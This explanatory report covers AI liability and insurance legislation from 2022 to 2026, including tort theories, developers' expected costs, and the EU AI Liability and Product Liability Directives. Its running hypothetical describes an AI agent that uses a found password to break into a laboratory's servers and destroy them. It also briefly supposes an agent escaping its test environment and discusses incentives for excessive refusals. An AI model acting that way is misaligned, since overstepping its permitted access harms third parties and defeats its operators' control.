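# AI liability and insurance legislation, 2022 to 2026: what was proposed, what became law and what it cost frontier developers

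## How liability and insurance rules can raise the cost of AI development

Liability law sets out who must pay when one party harms another. For AI, it governs claims against developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which put them to use. These companies can buy liability insurance, paying a regular premium to an insurer that promises to cover some of those claims. Between 2022 and 2026, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States proposed many changes to these rules. Some proposals would have helped injured people to sue, others would have shielded companies from suits, and a few would have made developers buy insurance. Many failed, including an EU directive that the European Commission withdrew and a California bill that the governor vetoed. The measures matter most to frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. There is often a deployer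 between a frontier developer and the person harmed.

Tort law, the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation, applies to AI without any new statute. Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, calls it "ambient", meaning that it is always in the background unless a law explicitly removes it. A new measure therefore raises or lowers a cost that developers already bear.

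### One accident under three rules

Suppose a frontier developer licenses its model to a software company, which uses it to build an agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. A retailer tells the agent to cut its cloud-storage bill. The agent finds an exposed password, uses it to enter a medical laboratory's servers and damages them beyond repair. The laboratory has never dealt with the retailer, the software company or the developer. It loses $40 million and wants the developer to pay.

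Under fault-based liability, or negligence, the laboratory must show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the damage. Duty is easy to show here. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or their property, whether or not a contract exists. Duty would be harder to show if the agent had locked the laboratory out for a week without damaging the machines. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances.

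Most of the dispute would be over reasonable care. The victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. Gabriel Weil notes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that not building the system does not count. Some scholars reduce the question to an inequality, P × L > B, though *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes that view as debated. On the usual reading, P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of the precaution. Suppose a check on which passwords an agent may use costs $500,000 a year and would remove a 5 percent yearly chance of a $40 million loss. A developer that skips the check is negligent on this test, because it saves $500,000 a year but exposes strangers to an expected loss of $2 million a year.

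Under strict liability, a plaintiff need only show that the developer's activity caused its loss, and the developer must pay no matter how careful it was. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas or keeping wild animals. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably join the list, but they describe courts as quite hesitant to add to it and generally unwilling to hold makers of dangerous objects strictly liable after the objects have left their possession.

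Product liability requires a defect in the thing supplied, and it is less strict than its reputation suggests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that American law imposes truly strict liability only for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its own design. For a defective design, the victim must show that a reasonable alternative existed, and for a defective warning, that the warning was inadequate. Proving either is close to proving negligence. The laboratory complains that the whole model behaves this way, which looks like a design problem, and Ramakrishnan doubts that such flaws count as manufacturing defects.

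The laboratory would also have to persuade the court that a model is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and concludes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Even if the court agreed that a model is a product, product liability would not cover the accident if the agent had escaped from the developer's own test environment before any sale, though negligence still could.

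### Why the victim's proof is hard

The laboratory knows that its servers are dead, but not why the agent used the password, what the developer's tests found, or how other developers handle the same problem. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, adds that the industry lacks clear standards for building and deploying agents, so courts have no baseline for judging a developer's care. Much of the missing evidence may be in logs that the developer or deployer controls, and *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that in such a case its absence "is not neutral".

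Ramakrishnan is less worried about the final result of a lawsuit than about the cost of reaching it. When a model does something egregious, the victim will probably find enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury. But finding that evidence costs money and the outcome is uncertain, which lowers the settlement the victim can expect and may deter them from suing. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer carelessness from a clear malfunction alone. Haykel suggests that legislatures go further and adopt a rebuttable presumption, which a court accepts as true unless the other side disproves it. Once the plaintiff showed that its loss came from the agent's departure from industry best practice, the developer would have to clear itself.

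When several companies are involved, the developer can blame the software company's settings while the software company blames the model. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to the US Senate, warned that smaller firms close to the accident may be sued first, although they often have less power to prevent it. Arnold recommended joint and several liability, under which the victim may collect the full sum from any responsible company, and the companies then divide the bill among themselves. A developer whose model is in high demand can partly undo this through contracts that make its customers cover its losses, and Arnold wanted Congress to limit such clauses.

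A user's misuse gives the developer another defence. If the retailer's employee had deliberately tricked the agent into attacking the laboratory, the developer would argue that the employee's act broke the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts now tend to accept this argument only where the misuse was unforeseeable. Many developers have weakened this defence by publicly acknowledging that serious misuse is possible. But foreseeability is a flexible standard, and some courts have shielded gun makers from liability for misuse that anyone could foresee.

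The victim's own fault can also reduce or bar recovery. If a jury found the laboratory 30 percent at fault for leaving the password where the agent could find it, the laboratory would recover $28 million of its $40 million in most states. Haykel counts five jurisdictions, including Virginia, where it would recover nothing because even 1 percent of fault bars a claim. Another 33 states bar claims once the victim's share of fault reaches 50 or 51 percent. Jurors may soften the effect of these rules. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a finding by Best and Donohue that juries were less likely to put a victim's share above half in states with a 51 percent bar than in states with no bar.

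### The developer's expected cost

From the developer's side, all of this comes down to a sum that it can estimate in advance:

expected yearly cost = (probability of harm × probability of liability × damages) + legal defence + compliance + insurance premiums

The probability of liability includes the probability of a settlement, since most viable claims settle. Damages include only what the developer pays itself, because premiums reflect what an insurer pays.

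All figures in this example and the table are invented. The laboratory's accident has a 5 percent chance of happening in a given year. If it happens, the developer has a 20 percent chance of having to pay $40 million in damages under negligence. Expected damages are therefore 0.05 × 0.20 × $40 million, or $0.4 million a year. The developer also spends $0.3 million a year on lawyers, $1 million on compliance and $0.5 million on general business insurance that does not cover this kind of accident, which brings its expected annual cost to $2.2 million. The table shows the effect of changing one rule at a time.

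| Rule | What moves | Expected damages | Defence | Compliance | Premiums | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | (starting point) | $0.4m | $0.3m | $1.0m | $0.5m | $2.2m |
| Negligence with a rebuttable presumption of fault | Probability of liability rises to 50% | $1.0m | $0.3m | $1.0m | $0.5m | $2.8m |
| Strict liability | Probability of liability rises to 80% | $1.6m | $0.3m | $1.0m | $0.5m | $3.4m |
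| Negligence plus compulsory outside audits | Compliance triples | $0.4m | $0.3m | $3.0m | $0.5m | $4.2m |
| Negligence plus compulsory insurance for the full loss | Damages turn into premiums | $0 | $0.3m | $1.0m | $1.1m | $2.4m |

Strict liability quadruples expected damages but raises the developer's total cost by only about half. With these numbers, the audit rule costs the developer more, even though the laboratory receives nothing under it. Compulsory insurance hardly changes the total for a company that could have paid the damages anyway. The company pays a regular premium, which includes the insurer's margin, instead of facing an uncertain loss.

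A safe harbour, which protects a company that meets stated conditions, lowers the probability of liability but usually adds compliance costs. Civil penalties, which go to the state, can add costs even when nobody has been harmed. A safety statute can raise the probability of liability even if it gives nobody a right to sue, because courts often treat a breach of safety rules as strong evidence of negligence.

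The table holds the probability of harm fixed, but a real developer would change it, perhaps by adding safeguards or by making the model less useful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. A developer that is strictly liable whenever someone uses the answer for self-harm has reason to make the model refuse far too often, because it would pay for the harm from bad outcomes while users keep most of the benefit from good ones. Defenders of strict liability, including Weil and the economist Steven Shavell, reply that governments can subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not reduce the incentive to refuse, and that a subsidy fine-grained enough to remove it would be very hard to run. That seems right for a technology with so many uses, and it means the formula understates the cost of strict liability by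 leaving out the revenue a developer gives up when its model refuses.

The probabilities are also the developer's own guesses. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the company most eager to release may be the one that most underestimates its risks, and that such a company would expect to pay little under any liability rule.

### What a firm owns, and what it fears

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that because people cannot pay more than they own, someone with $30,000 of assets treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. In Shavell's model, the efficient level of care x minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss if one happens. Under strict liability, an uninsured firm that is indifferent to risk and has assets y, smaller than L, minimises x + p(x)y instead. If its assets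 are worth 30 percent of the possible loss, it stops spending on care while another dollar would still prevent about $3.33 of expected harm. The problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes reasonable care is not liable at all, so taking that care can be worthwhile even if the firm could not pay for the full loss.

Such a firm also has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. This is the standard argument for making insurance compulsory. Under strict liability, a start-up with $12 million would count the laboratory's accident as an expected cost of $0.48 million rather than $1.6 million. A premium based on the full loss would make up the difference. Whether the start-up then took more care would depend on how well the insurer could observe its precautions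 and adjust the premium for them.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tests whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025. Several start-ups plausibly could not, while OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed by raising more money from investors. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, had earlier treated developers' limited assets as the industry's main distortion, but now thinks the race for market share matters at least as much. Trout doubts that OpenAI's chief executive would act very differently if the company had to keep $20 billion in cash to cover an accident.

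A proposed law can also change behaviour before it takes effect, even if it never does. When it became clear that the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 would in effect lift the dollar limits on liability for spills, shippers and cargo owners began rearranging their affairs to reduce their exposure. At least one oil company reportedly started moving legal title to some of its oil elsewhere. These changes were a response to a threatened cost, but they did not make tankers safer. Ramakrishnan worries about a similar response in AI, where the prospect of being sued can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. A failed bill may therefore have cost developers something, in lawyers' time or altered plans, but a change in their conduct while it was pending is weak evidence of how much.

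### Three tests of a real cost

How much a measure can raise costs depends partly on whether it is in force. A bill that did not become law gave victims no claim and officials no power to fine, though it may have frightened companies.

A rule may not raise costs for the firm that trains the model, because many AI rules apply to deployers. Deployers may pass some of the cost to the developer by negotiating lower prices or demanding guarantees, but a developer with a sought-after model can write contracts that shift costs to deployers.

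The total strict-liability cost in the table, $3.4 million, is less than a tenth of one percent of what OpenAI alone spent on research and development in 2024, which an estimate cited by Trout puts at more than $5 billion. By 2026, Ramakrishnan put the combined spending of the leading developers and their cloud partners in the hundreds of billions. A liability rule would significantly affect a budget of that size only if it exposed the developer to a great many such accidents, or to one that was thousands of times more expensive.

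## 2022 to 2025: the EU AI Liability Directive, from proposal to withdrawal

On 28 September 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on civil liability for harm caused by AI. Member states would have had two years to pass national laws putting its rules into effect. The Commission presented the proposal alongside a revision of the Product Liability Directive, under which producers pay for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The AI directive would have covered fault-based claims under national law.

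The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a running history of the file, records that Parliament voted in 2020 for a resolution by Axel Voss, a centre-right German member, calling for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) left the questions of strict liability and compulsory insurance to a review five years after the deadline for national laws. The Commission thought the products that might justify strict liability were not yet widely on sale. It also refused to reverse the burden of proof, which would have made companies show they were not at fault, because it feared the extra risk would hamper innovation.

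The remaining provisions would help victims prove that a company was at fault and what that fault had caused. A company that had met its duties of care would still owe them nothing.

### Disclosure and the presumption

The directive relied heavily on the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, which was still a draft in 2022. The AI Act requires companies to keep technical documents and logs for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for recruitment and credit scoring. But it gives injured people no right to see those records. Article 3 of the directive would have let a court order their disclosure by the system's "provider" (roughly, the company that develops it and puts it on the market) or its deployer.

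A victim could ask for such an order before suing, which would have helped people who did not yet know whom to sue. The victim first had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused, and had to present enough facts to make a claim plausible. The court could order only what the claim needed, and it had to consider trade secrets. It could order a company outside the lawsuit to provide evidence only after the claimant had made every proportionate attempt to get it from the defendant.

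If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the duty of care that the missing evidence related to. The defendant could then try to prove otherwise.

The other device, in Article 4, concerned causation. When a person's carelessness injures someone through an AI system, the causal chain has two links:

fault → output of the AI system → damage

The second link is often clear, but the first can be very hard to prove because it may require explaining why the system produced that output. Article 4 would have let the court presume only the first link. It would also have covered missing outputs, such as a diagnostic program's failure to flag a tumour.

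The proposal set three conditions for this presumption. First, the claimant had to establish the defendant's fault, unless the court had already presumed it because the defendant disobeyed an order. The fault also had to be a breach of a duty directly intended to prevent that sort of damage. A provider's failure to file documents with a regulator, for example, would not have helped someone injured by its robot. Second, it had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output. Third, the claimant had to prove that the output had caused the damage.

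For providers of high-risk systems, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted as fault for this purpose. These were breaches of the requirements on training data quality, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, and failure to correct or withdraw a system that broke the rules. Deployers were at fault if they ignored the instructions for use or fed the system irrelevant data. For AI outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court found it "excessively difficult" for the claimant to prove the link between the fault and the system's output. The defendant could rebut the presumption in every case.

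### One claim, with and without the directive

Suppose a 54-year-old warehouse manager applies for a job at a logistics company that screens applications with software bought from a vendor. The software rejects her within minutes, before anyone has read her application. She has the advertised qualifications and suspects that her age counted against her.

Without the directive, a rejected applicant has to prove that the vendor or the employer was at fault, that this fault led to her rejection and that the rejection harmed her, but she doesn't know how the software scores people. EU equality law makes her task somewhat easier, since she need only present enough facts to suggest discrimination (a prima facie case) before the other side has to answer. But those facts are likely to be in the vendor's files.

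Under the directive, she would first ask the vendor for its training data records. If the vendor refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure, citing her qualifications, the advertisement and the speed of the rejection. The timing alone might not make her claim plausible, so it would help to find other rejected applicants her age. If the court granted the order, the records might show that the vendor trained the software on ten years of past hires, almost none of them over 50, and never examined the data for bias. That would probably breach the AI Act's data-quality rules. If the vendor defied the order, the court would presume the breach.

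The applicant would then have proved fault. The data rules exist partly to prevent discrimination, and the skewed data is reasonably likely to have influenced her score. She could also show that the software's output ended her application, so the court would presume that the skewed data had caused that output. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) gives much the same example, in which a provider neglects its training data and is held responsible for the resulting discrimination.

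The vendor could still defend itself by showing that the software rejected everyone without a forklift licence and that she had none. It could also argue that the records it had handed over gave her all she needed to prove causation herself, in which case the court could not apply the presumption. The Commission intended this as an incentive for vendors to keep good records and disclose them. National rules, which the directive left unchanged, would also require her to prove the value of what she lost. That would be difficult because she was one of perhaps two hundred applicants.

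If the vendor had used balanced data and met its other obligations, neither mechanism would have made it pay, even if the software had scored her lower because of her age. Under strict liability, she could have recovered damages by showing that the software caused her loss.

If a recruiter had instead looked at her low score and then decided to reject her, the directive would not have applied, because the Commission saw no special difficulty in tracing harm to a person who had merely taken an AI system's advice. This reasoning fits poorly with how people use such software. A recruiter with four hundred scores to get through may approve nearly all of them, and the AI Act itself requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight, so the exclusion might have removed many of the cases the directive seemed made for.

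The 2022 text exposed frontier developers to less risk than the vendor. If the vendor had built its software on a frontier developer's model, the disclosure power would have applied to the vendor, as provider of the high-risk system, and to the employer. The European Commission explained that requests could not go to parties with no obligations under the AI Act, and the draft obligations it relied on applied mainly to high-risk systems.

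The directive would also have done little for the laboratory in the earlier example, whose servers an AI agent destroyed while trying to cut a retailer's storage bill. Managing cloud storage does not look like a high-risk use, so the laboratory would have had to prove the developer's negligence without an Article 3 order before it could ask the court to presume that the negligence had caused the agent's behaviour. It could at least have brought a claim, since the directive covered companies as well as individuals.

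### What the Commission expected it to cost

The Commission estimated that the directive would raise liability insurance premiums by €5.35 million to €16.1 million a year across the EU. It used premiums as the measure because it expected most companies that might have to pay damages to be insured, and so to bear them through slightly higher premiums. It had no claims data. Most of the products were not yet on the market, and the Commission knew of no court case in which the problem had come up. It therefore started from the size of the AI market and reached its estimate in six steps, the last five of which appear in the table below the market figures.

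| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI market in 2020 | €3.473bn | €10.737bn |
| AI's share of €42bn in yearly liability premiums, based on its share of a €14 trillion economy | €10.67m | €32.21m |
| Double it, because insurers lack data on AI and will charge for the uncertainty | €21.34m | €64.42m |
| Keep a third, for the kinds of claim that the directive could affect | €7.11m | €21.47m |
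| Take 15 percent of that as the increase | €1.07m | €3.22m |
| Multiply by five, for market growth to 2025 | €5.35m | €16.1m |

The doubling, the third, the 15 percent and the final five are all judgements. The 15 percent matters most, and the reasons for it are qualitative. For instance, courts in many countries could already order disclosure or presume facts, and clearer law would push premiums down as well as up. The method also assumes that, apart from the temporary doubling, a euro of AI business carries about as much liability risk as a euro of any other business. Still, the cost is unlikely to have been large, because the directive would only have made existing claims easier to prove. Even if the high estimate were ten times too low, the cost would be about €160 million a year for all companies in the EU together.

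The Commission had slightly more evidence for its estimate of litigation costs. Legal experts in 13 countries estimated what a victim would pay for technical expertise, and their figures for AI cases ranged from €400 in Slovakia to as much as €75,000 in France. On average, a case involving AI cost €4,149 more than one without it. The Commission assumed that the directive would remove about half of this difference, saving the victim about €2,000 per case. It also assumed that the defendant's costs would rise by 10 to 80 percent of that saving, or €200 to €1,600 per case, which is trivial for a large company.

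The Commission expected the directive to add €500 million to €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025. It took the part of the market that uncertain or inconsistent liability rules would affect, €10.2 billion to €21.3 billion, and assumed growth of 5 percent. That figure came from a study by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that clearer liability rules would raise cross-border trade by 5 to 7 percent in six groups of products: autonomous vehicles, drones, traffic systems, warehouse robots, medical diagnosis, and robotic lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners. But Deloitte's estimate was for a different set of rules, which combined easier proof with strict liability for some kinds of AI, and the Commission had dropped the strict liability. The Commission acknowledged the mismatch but said that most of the gain would come from legal certainty in any case, which may be right.

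None of the six product groups included general-purpose models, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the Commission published these figures. The figures are therefore a poor guide to what the directive would have cost a frontier developer, even if they were sound for products such as lawnmowers.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's own reviewer of impact assessments, examined a draft in April 2022. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022) was "positive with reservations" and found significant shortcomings, though the proposal later described it as a positive opinion "with comments". The Board did not think the draft had shown that the benefits to business would exceed the costs, and it pointed out that businesses themselves seemed to disagree. It also told the drafters to state openly that member states had chosen not to take part in the consultations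 designed for them. The final assessment explained the limits of Deloitte's figures at some length.

Insurers doubted the premium estimate for another reason. In its *Key messages on European Commission's proposal on the AI Liability Directive*, the trade body Insurance Europe called the threshold for disclosure too vague. It feared a move towards discovery, the broad exchange of evidence before trial that makes American lawsuits expensive, and warned that some insurers would raise premiums or decline to offer cover. Although insurers have an interest in narrow liability rules, this is a fair objection to the Commission's estimate. The Commission treated disclosure as nearly free because companies would already have the documents, but the expensive part of American discovery is often the argument over which documents to hand over.

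### From proposal to withdrawal

By February 2023, stakeholders and academics were questioning whether the directive would work, whether it fitted with the AI Act and whether it would harm innovation, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2023). Parliament gave the file to its Legal Affairs Committee, with Voss as rapporteur, responsible for drafting the committee's position. Work then stopped for more than a year, until the EU had adopted the AI Act. There was good reason to wait, since the directive borrowed its definitions of "high-risk", "provider" and "user" from the Act, whose text was still changing.

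In July 2024 the Commission's staff sent Parliament and the member states an updated version that matched the final AI Act. *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, describes it as placing more responsibility on companies that deploy AI. That month Voss worried about overlap with the new product liability rules, but thought those rules left enough "loopholes" to justify continuing with the directive.

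Parliament had also commissioned its own study of the proposal, which had barely moved in two years. The study, published on 19 September 2024, would have made the directive matter to frontier developers by extending it to "high-impact" AI. According to LexBlog, this new category would have included general-purpose systems, autonomous vehicles and some insurance software. The study discussed a mixture of fault-based and strict liability. It also recommended widening the directive's subject from AI to software in general and turning it into a regulation, which applies directly in every member state without national laws to implement it.

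Member states' comments on the proposal became public in October 2024, but their governments had held only preliminary discussions in a working party. In December, members of the Legal Affairs Committee disagreed about whether the EU needed common rules of this kind. The committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025. Voss planned to publish a draft report in June, with votes in committee in January 2026 and in the full Parliament in February.

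On 11 February 2025 the Commission adopted its work programme for the year, which listed the directive among the proposals it meant to withdraw. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) called this a surprise and counted 37 withdrawals. In May, Parliament's Internal Market Committee, which had an advisory role, called the directive premature and unnecessary and urged the Legal Affairs Committee to propose its rejection. The Commission formally withdrew the directive on 6 October 2025.

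### Why the Commission gave up

In its work programme, the Commission gave the reason as "No foreseeable agreement", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. No agreement was in sight, but no one had put the matter to a vote, and slow progress was weak evidence of deadlock because work had long been paused for the AI Act. Poland, which chaired the member states' meetings in the first half of 2025, had said it was interested in continuing. The Commission was predicting failure, and it gave up on the proposal before the rapporteur had published a draft.

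Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, pointed to fragmented national rules. This criticism of the directive is reasonable, because it set only a minimum. Countries could keep a reversed burden of proof or their own strict liability rules, and national law still defined fault and damage. The Commission had conceded in 2022 that this would not create "an entirely level playing field", but it chose a minimum because it expected strong opposition from member states to anything more uniform. The criticism supports replacing the directive with a regulation, as Parliament's study had proposed, but not withdrawing it without a replacement, which leaves 27 sets of national rules without even a common minimum.

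Voss blamed the technology industry. "Instead of standing up to them, the Commission has caved," he told the IAPP, adding that large technology companies were terrified of having to answer for the harm their systems cause. The European branch of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, welcomed the decision. Others suspected US influence. Outlets including eWeek reported the withdrawal alongside US Vice President JD Vance's attack on Europe's "excessive regulation", which he made at an AI summit in Paris on the day the Commission adopted its programme.

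The speech itself is very unlikely to have caused the withdrawal. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes to withdraw its proposal for an AI Liability Directive* reports that the work programme came out that same evening, and a list of 37 withdrawals would have taken longer than an afternoon to prepare. Earlier pressure from the American government or from companies is harder to rule out. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says American opposition may have had some influence, but notes that the directive's prospects were already poor before the summit. Voss said only that lobbying was the likely answer, and cited no document or meeting as evidence.

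The Commission also had its own reasons to cut rules. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, told the same summit that "we have to cut red tape", and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes a programme with several initiatives to simplify EU law. If the Commission wanted to be seen withdrawing digital legislation, it would have looked for a proposal with few defenders.

The AI Liability Directive had few supporters from the beginning, at least among those who would have to pass it or comply with it. In the consultation before the proposal, 80 of 92 citizens supported disclosure of information, as did 30 of 32 consumer groups, universities and other non-business organisations. But businesses split almost evenly on disclosure, and 54 of 86 opposed shifting the burden of proof. Member states had stayed away from the consultations meant for them. The proposal offered advocates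 of strict liability only a review clause, which gave them little reason to fight for it, and it exposed companies to a new, though small, litigation risk.

In 2024 the EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive, which brought software and AI clearly within strict liability for defective products. Insurance Europe relied on this in its *Updated key messages on the Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)*. Because the stronger half of the 2022 package was already law, it was easier to argue that the other half was unnecessary. The Internal Market Committee's opinion came three months after the Commission announced the withdrawal, so it cannot have caused the decision, but it suggests that the Commission had judged the mood in Parliament fairly well.

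Weak support seems to best explain why the Commission could drop the directive so easily, and its turn to simplification why it did so in February 2025. American and industry pressure probably contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

### What the withdrawal left uncovered

A better argument for keeping the directive than the one about lobbyists was that it did not duplicate the AI Act, under which regulators can issue fines but those fines do not compensate the people harmed. Voss told the IAPP that critics who thought the directive redundant had missed its purpose, because the AI Act is meant to prevent harm and the directive would have applied only once harm had occurred.

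The revised Product Liability Directive does not help her either. It compensates individuals, mainly for injury and damaged property, and she lost a chance at a job. It does not cover the laboratory because the laboratory is a company. The AI Liability Directive would have covered any kind of victim and any kind of damage that national law recognises, including discrimination and purely financial loss. Those are the harms most likely to come from software that scores, ranks and refuses people.

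It is less clear how much such victims have lost. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, told the IAPP that victims of discrimination by AI can still sue under national law, and that the differences between countries usually have little effect on the outcome. Ani Nozadze, a compliance specialist, expected companies to lose as well, since member states may now write their own rules and leave businesses with a patchwork. The Commission had predicted such a patchwork in 2022, when it found plans to clarify AI liability in the national strategies of Czechia, Italy, Malta, Poland and Portugal. Courts can often reach a fair result under existing law, as the Commission itself believed, but a claimant who cannot predict whether they will do so may never sue.

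After the formal withdrawal, the directive's supporters made at least one further attempt to save it, apparently by proposing a legal challenge to the Commission's decision. The Legal Affairs Committee rejected that proposal on 3 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission had said in February that it would assess whether to table another proposal or choose a different approach. Digital Policy Alert's timeline, which ends with the December vote, shows no new proposal.

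## 2022 to 2026: software becomes a product under EU liability law

The Commission's other proposal of September 2022, to replace the 1985 Product Liability Directive, did become law. The European Parliament and the member states adopted it on 23 October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2853. Member states must apply the new rules from 9 December 2026.

The 1985 directive defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity. A program sold on a disc could count as a movable item, but a program running on someone else's servers looks more like a service. *Product Liability*, a brief by the European think tank cep, notes that not everyone accepted software as a product under the old rules. A victim of faulty software might therefore first have to establish that it was a product, as American plaintiffs still do. The old rules also barred recovery for property damage worth less than €500, according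 to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022).

### What counts as a product, and who made it

The final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Liability for defective products* (2024), adds software to the definition of a product, whether the customer installs it on a device, uses it through the cloud or pays for it by subscription. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, give AI systems as an example and treat their providers as manufacturers. Information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the contents of e-books and media files, or bare source code.

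A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has someone else make it, or puts their own name on it. A bank that offers a licensed chatbot under its own brand therefore counts as the chatbot's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, the victim can also sue the importer or any authorised representative the manufacturer has appointed in the EU.

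The rules on components matter to frontier developers because their models often reach the public inside other companies' products. A component is any item, tangible or not, that forms part of a product or connects to it. This includes a "related service", which is a digital service that the product needs to perform one of its functions, such as the supply of traffic data to a navigation system. A model that an app calls over the internet should count as a component, either as an item connected to the app or as a related service. Under Article 8, if a defective component makes a product defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the product's maker, provided that the product's maker integrated the component or agreed to its integration.

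The text mentions only AI systems, never AI models, and the AI Act treats the two separately. A developer could argue that a model is just a very large set of numbers, and so counts as information. This argument looks weak if the developer runs the model on its own servers and sells access, because its customers are then paying for software in operation. A developer that only publishes the numbers for others to download has a better argument.

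The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exempt some developers of open models. A university that posts a model online would normally qualify. If a company then built the model into a paid app, victims could sue the company but not the university. A frontier developer that publishes a model to attract customers to its cloud service less clearly qualifies, because the directive covers free products supplied in the course of business. The recitals also describe open-source software as software that anyone may freely use, modify and redistribute, so a model whose licence forbids certain uses might not qualify even if it is supplied non-commercially.

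Customers often modify models before using them, for instance by fine-tuning (training a model further on their own examples). Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, becomes a manufacturer too. But a change that the original manufacturer authorised counts as within its control. A developer that sells fine-tuning as a service might therefore remain liable for the models its customers fine-tune.

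### When software is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public is entitled to expect, not how careful the manufacturer was. The victim does not have to describe a reasonable alternative design, as they would under American law. But the manufacturer does not pay for all the harm its product does. Someone who cuts a finger on a sharp knife has no claim, and a court could decide that the public is not entitled to expect a chatbot to be right every time.

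Article 7 lists circumstances that a court must consider when deciding whether a product is defective. Those relevant to AI include the product's ability to learn after release, its cybersecurity, the needs of the people it is meant for, and its reasonably foreseeable use. Foreseeable use covers some misuse, such as the predictable behaviour of children. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, so a notice telling chatbot users to check the answers would not be enough. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so a developer can fix a fault without conceding liability.

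Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. This defence will rarely help an AI company, because it fails if the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety while the product is within the manufacturer's control. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it. The directive does not require manufacturers to issue security updates, but a developer is liable for damage caused by a dangerous security flaw unless it supplied a fix that the owner did not install.

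### What the victim has to prove

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. To help claimants do this, Article 9 lets courts order the company being sued to disclose evidence. As under the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, the claimant must first show that the claim is plausible, and the order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who attends a hearing.

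Defendants may have to compile new documents from the evidence they hold, as well as hand over existing files, and the court can require them to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey, warns that many member states do not protect communications with a company's in-house lawyers, so these may also have to be disclosed. The defendant can also seek evidence from the claimant. Unlike the AI Liability Directive, the Product Liability Directive leaves disclosure orders before a lawsuit, and orders against companies that are not party to it, to national law.

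Article 10 then sets out five situations in which the court must presume part of the claim.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective |
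| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The defendant can rebut each presumption. The last one is the most useful for claims about AI. The recitals list machine learning as a source of difficulty, along with causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining how an AI system works internally. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. The claimant then only has to show that a defect was likely, even in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability.

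### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence, a manufacturer does not have to pay if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the company knew. The relevant period can last as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which for an online model may be the whole time it is in use. If researchers described a fault a year after launch and the developer kept the model running unchanged, it probably could not rely on the fault having been undiscoverable at launch.

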